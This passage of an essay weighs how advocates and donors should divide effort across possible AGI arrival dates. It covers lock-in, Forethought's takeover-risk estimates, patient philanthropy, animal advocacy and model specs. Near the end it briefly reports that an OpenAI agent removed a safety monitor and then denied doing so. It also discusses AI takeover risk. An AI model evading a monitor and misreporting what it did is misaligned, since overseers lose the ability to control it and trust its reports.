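The threshold for *c* × *s* depends heavily on how long lock-in lasts. If lock-in lasted a million years instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall from 4% to 0.04%, and nearly any campaign would pass. Someone who doubts that such small probabilities should guide decisions will trust the larger numbers less. The threshold also depends on the assumption of steady growth. If a quarter of the work achieved only 1% of the effect, because laws change only after most people agree, the locked-in result would be worth at most 100 units. If a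 quarter of the work achieved half the effect, as Baumann's argument about small minorities suggests it might, the locked-in result would be worth 5,000 units, and the threshold would be 2%.

The totals also don't account for effort. A campaign that stops after ten years takes only a quarter of the work of the full one. Without lock-in, the full campaign produces 2.5 units per year of work. With lock-in, the shortened campaign produces 250 units per year of work before the adjustments, so it gives the better return on effort whenever *c* × *s* is above 1%.

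This comparison changes both the speed of the transition and whether it brings lock-in. If a slower transition would also have ended in lock-in, but after year 40, the finished campaign would have been worth 10,000 units, and the fast transition would have destroyed three-quarters of that value. Each year of work would have produced 250 units in either case, but the slower transition would have allowed 40 years of work instead of ten.

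Speed can therefore raise the value of a year's work only if it makes lock-in more likely or longer-lasting. It might do so by giving one company or country a lead that others have no time to close, or by forcing governments to adopt permanent rules before they have tried temporary ones. But such a lead would also take influence away from most of the people a public campaign could persuade.

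## How to divide effort between early and late arrival

People who want to promote better values have to choose their projects before they know which forecast is right. Persuading an AI company to change a policy might take two years, while founding an academic field might take fifteen. If AGI arrives in 2029, only the policy change will be finished in time.

Planning for a single median date is a mistake. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) puts his median for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80% range of three to a hundred years from now. A plan that works only if AI arrives around 2038 would fail in most of the futures he considers realistic. The interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists two other mistakes: treating uncertainty as a reason to carry on as usual, and choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that achieves the most.

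### Probability times leverage

A better method is to consider several arrival dates and give each one a weight:

weight of a scenario = its probability × the difference your work can make in it

The second factor is often called leverage. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving late, but a year of work would achieve three times as much if it came early. The two scenarios should then get equal weight.

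The arrival date is also only a rough guide to when the most important decisions will be made, so a project that finishes a few years after AGI arrives might still influence many of them.

Many people in AI safety think early arrival deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the main reasons. Few people are prepared for early arrival, so each of them matters more. It is easier to predict which companies and governments will be in charge in two years than in twenty. People who prepare for early arrival can also change plans if AGI doesn't come early, but those who prepare for late arrival can't get the lost years back if it does.

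The last reason doesn't apply to work made up of many steps that have to happen in order, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, because people can't rush it at the end. Delaney also points out that people early in their careers will have more influence if AGI comes later.

### Forethought's reply

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the usual view. They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 scenario, a leading US company probably automates AI research first, progress afterwards is very fast, and governments have hardly begun to use AI. By 2035, institutions have had a decade to get used to AI, though China might be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

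MacAskill and Taylor separate two ways to improve the future. If *P* is the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *V* is the value of the future without one, then

- reducing the risk of takeover gains (increase in *P*) × *V*
- improving the future if there is no takeover gains *P* × (increase in *V*)

Preventing a takeover achieves less if the future would then go badly for other reasons, but the usual argument for early arrival is based only on how much people can raise *P*. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions being met. The table lists Taylor's figures first.

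| Condition for a very good future | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and reach good compromises | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
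| Estimated value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Both found that 2035 gives the best future. (Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) Her reasoning about concentrated power shows why the middle date does well, since the total risk is lowest then. She thinks a coup in a dominant United States becomes less likely as the world gets more time to prepare, so its contribution to the risk falls from about 19% in 2027 to 5.5% in 2035 and 2.5% in 2045. But she also thinks China becomes more likely to gain a decisive lead, which would bring a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power, so China's contribution rises from 5% to 15% and then 25%.

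These estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor say that on a different day they might easily have found that 2027 gives the best future. The case against 2045 also depends heavily on their assumptions about China.

By Taylor's figures, people working to prevent a takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk at least 29% more in it than in the 2035 scenario. By MacAskill's, the threshold is 54%. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the threshold. Donors are less likely to, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

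Promoting better values is mostly part of the other kind of work, which is improving the future if there is no takeover. Forethought tentatively recommends aiming this work at later arrival dates, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AGI arrives then. Forethought is less sure that later arrival leaves more room for improvement. People concerned about AI safety now have close contacts at the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese company.

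The analysis covers only leverage, so it has to be combined with a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It appeared in January 2026, before many forecasters moved their dates earlier. For someone who has since doubled their probability of the 2027 scenario, that change matters more than a 29% or 54% difference in the value of the future.

### An example with two projects

Suppose a group can work on a quick project that produces results in two years or a slow one that produces results in fifteen. AGI might arrive in 2029, 2036 or 2046. The invented numbers below show how much good each project would do if the group put all its effort into it.

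| Project | AGI in 2029 | AGI in 2036 | AGI in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The quick project does the most good if AGI comes early, when few others are prepared. The slow project achieves nothing unless it finishes in time. If it does, it is worth 8, because something that grows 15% a year is about eight times as large after 15 years.

Multiplying these values by the probability of each date gives an expected value for each project, *Q* for the quick one and *S* for the slow one. If each project has diminishing returns, so that four times the effort does only twice as much good, the best share of effort for the quick project is

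Q² / (Q² + S²)

| Median date | Chance of 2029, 2036, 2046 | *Q* | *S* | Best share for the quick project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 60%, 25%, 15% | 2.45 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 2036 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2046 | 15%, 25%, 60% | 1.55 | 4.8 | 9% |

With a median arrival date of 2036, the slow project gets half of the effort even though it has only a 25% chance of finishing in time, because its large benefit makes up for the low probability.

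The assumption about leverage matters about as much as the date. If the quick project were worth 1 in every scenario, its share would fall to 41% with a median of 2029 and 20% with a median of 2036. The slow project's values of zero may also be too low. If lock-in could preserve the gains of an unfinished campaign, the slow project might be worth 2 when AGI arrives in 2036. With a median of 2036, the quick project's share would then fall from 50% to 31%.

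These shares suit a group or a whole community better than one person, who usually achieves more by specialising. If returns did not diminish, all the effort should go to whichever project had the higher expected value.

### Movements, education and institutions

Movement building can justify a long wait because a movement's growth compounds. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, has grown 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and about six to 55 times as large in 2045. The highest figure is hard to believe, since movements often lose momentum or change their aims.

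One example from Ord's own experience is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. He also estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a 20% chance that AI will transform the world within that time, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI.

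His examples are successes, and many other movements and books achieve little. His conclusion also depends on his dates. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would expect most books started today to come out too late.

Educating students takes even longer. A student who is 18 now will be about 27 in 2035, old enough to work in AI policy but probably too young to run an agency. Teaching officials who already make decisions about AI would affect policy much sooner, though they have fewer working years left.

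Some political reform efforts also take effect sooner than others. MacAskill and Taylor think supporting candidates for state or junior national office makes more sense if AGI comes in 2035 or 2045, because those candidates need time to rise. Helping someone win a powerful office in the next election could matter much sooner. Building up AI safety research in China is also slow and would be most useful if AGI came late, when China is more likely to lead in AI.

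Ord adds that reformers planning for a later arrival should avoid plans that depend on today's leaders, companies or technology. A good relationship with one chief executive may help little by 2035, but a public agency with its own experts could still be useful whichever company leads.

### Investing to give later

Patient philanthropy means investing money now and giving it away much later, perhaps after a century. The economist Philip Trammell developed the idea and discussed it in *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History*, a 2019 talk. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) summarises the case for waiting, which is that the money grows and future donors know more about how to use it. Trammell thinks these benefits outweigh the risks, including financial losses and changes in society's values.

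At 7% a year, $10 billion grows to $8.68 trillion in a century. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* uses these figures to object that poor people given the money today could invest it and earn the same return. The case for waiting therefore can't rest on growth alone and has to depend on the donor having better opportunities or better knowledge later.

How to divide effort also depends on whether the present is an unusually good time to influence the future. In 2019 MacAskill argued that it probably isn't the most influential time in history. Humanity may have a very long future, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the most influential people were alive now, and later generations will probably know more. That argument supports saving resources for later. But he has since turned to what he called, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, "AGI preparedness", because he takes seriously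 the possibility of human-level AI within a few years.

AGI would leave less time for invested money to grow before it is needed. At 7% a year, money grows by only about 23% in three years but doubles in ten. If a fund is designed to pay out in 2126, people might settle the most important questions decades before then.

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Davidson now defend saving for a much shorter period. They argue that large donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion. Investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and donors could use large numbers of AIs as researchers without the delays of recruiting people. The money could pay for work on defences against biological weapons or on neglected questions in moral philosophy. They think the case is much weaker for small donors.

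According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, by the funding platform Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30% to 50% instead.

Its main argument is that other donors' investments will grow too. Suppose someone could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding in their field. If they wait, their money might grow to $10 billion. But other donors' holdings in AI companies could grow just as fast and bring the field's funding to $1 trillion a year, so the same donor would provide only 1%.

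This assumes that a donor's influence depends on their share of the total. If AI researchers could turn each extra dollar into useful work, $10 billion might still achieve more than $1 billion does now. But a great deal of new money is coming. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes MacAskill's prediction that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring "a huge unlock of charitable money" over the next year.

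Manifund also argues that organisations need time to learn what works, and that handing hundreds of billions of dollars to very capable AI would come close to letting it take over. MacAskill partly shares the first concern, and worries that his argument would fail if giving well at large scale required years of practical experience that AI couldn't shorten. He also says the best use of money now is often whatever will let donors give more effectively later. Grants that start new organisations would do that, so the two sides disagree less about what to fund now than you would expect from their percentages.

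### Animal advocacy

If AGI comes before campaigners have changed how people treat animals, it could make animals' lives much better or much worse. AI could make meat substitutes cheap enough to replace most animal farming, but farmers could also use it to pack animals more densely or to replace cows with fish, which produce protein more efficiently.

Some animal advocates have therefore proposed a new goal for the movement. Instead of trying to end factory farming by 2100, it would try to ensure by 2030 that advanced AI and the people who control it take animals' interests into account. It would keep some effort for slower work in case AGI comes later. Their concrete proposals include:

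- campaigning among AI developers and officials in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area and Beijing, instead of among the general public
- publishing collections of text that express concern for animals, so that developers can train models on them
- having people who care about animals help to rate models' answers during training
- asking governments to include animals in the rules for AI
- persuading the people likely to control AGI to support meat substitutes and to care about wild animals

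Training text may be the weakest of these methods. Developers shape the values a model expresses largely by rewarding the answers they prefer, so persuading the staff who decide what to reward may be more effective. Several of the projects would also be useful if AGI took decades. Meat substitutes would reduce the number of farmed animals, and contacts at AI companies could last for years.

Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, also asks whether developers are on track to make superintelligence do what they intend. If superintelligence is far away, advocates can work on moral philosophy, widening the moral circle and traditional campaigns. If it is close and developers are on track, he recommends research on making AI care about all beings that can suffer, and campaigns aimed at the leading AI companies. If it is close and developers aren't on track, he thinks none of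 this work will help and the priority is to prevent a catastrophe.

Dickens recommends that the community as a whole prepare for all three futures while individuals specialise. Some skills are useful in more than one of them. For example, a campaigner who has persuaded supermarkets to stop selling eggs from caged hens could use that experience to put pressure on an AI developer.

Some people would rather wait because AI might later solve moral problems better than people can. OscarD (2026), in *Is AI welfare work puntable?*, considers this argument as it applies to AI welfare and thinks it is probably wrong. An early takeover could lock in bad values before anyone has worked out how to treat AI systems. Even without lock-in, some people might send out missions to settle space without thinking about AI welfare.

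### Writing values into AI systems

Advocates could also try to influence the documents that describe how AI should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The first, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, is faithfulness to what people intend. The others are avoiding harm, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to choose for themselves, and care.

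Changing such a document can be much faster than changing public opinion. For example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Model Spec's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected by what the model does. An animal advocate would want "those affected" to include animals. If OpenAI agreed and trained its models accordingly, the change could reach all of its users within a few model releases.

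But a company that can add a value quickly can also remove it quickly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI cut most of the earlier version's sections on loving humanity and being curious, treating them as style guidance. He considers this a mistake. The spec's strictest prohibitions didn't change, so an advocate who wants a value to last would do better to get it into those than into the defaults, which users can override.

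A written value also matters only if training instills it in the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before updating the Spec, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Companies also disagree about which values to write down and how. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Microsoft published its own rules in September. Few people would object to OpenAI's five values, but they often conflict, and the important choices are about which should take priority. If animal advocates started lobbying over those choices, meat producers could too, which might lead to the kind of wasteful competition that Christiano warned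 about.

This method is fast because few people decide. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, sets the limits and trains the models, while developers and users can make choices only within those limits. OpenAI's interests may also affect what it writes. Its *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its main goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) said that control of AI shouldn't be concentrated in a few hands. The company has asked the public where they disagree with the new version, but it doesn't have to accept their answers.

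The new version also limits how far anyone could use OpenAI's models to spread their own values. Under its rules, a model shouldn't decide what people really want or what a future society should choose. It can point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them reconsider, but the user decides. A model that followed these rules could tell someone planning a menu how farmers raise chickens, if that seemed relevant, but it would still help them prepare a chicken dish.
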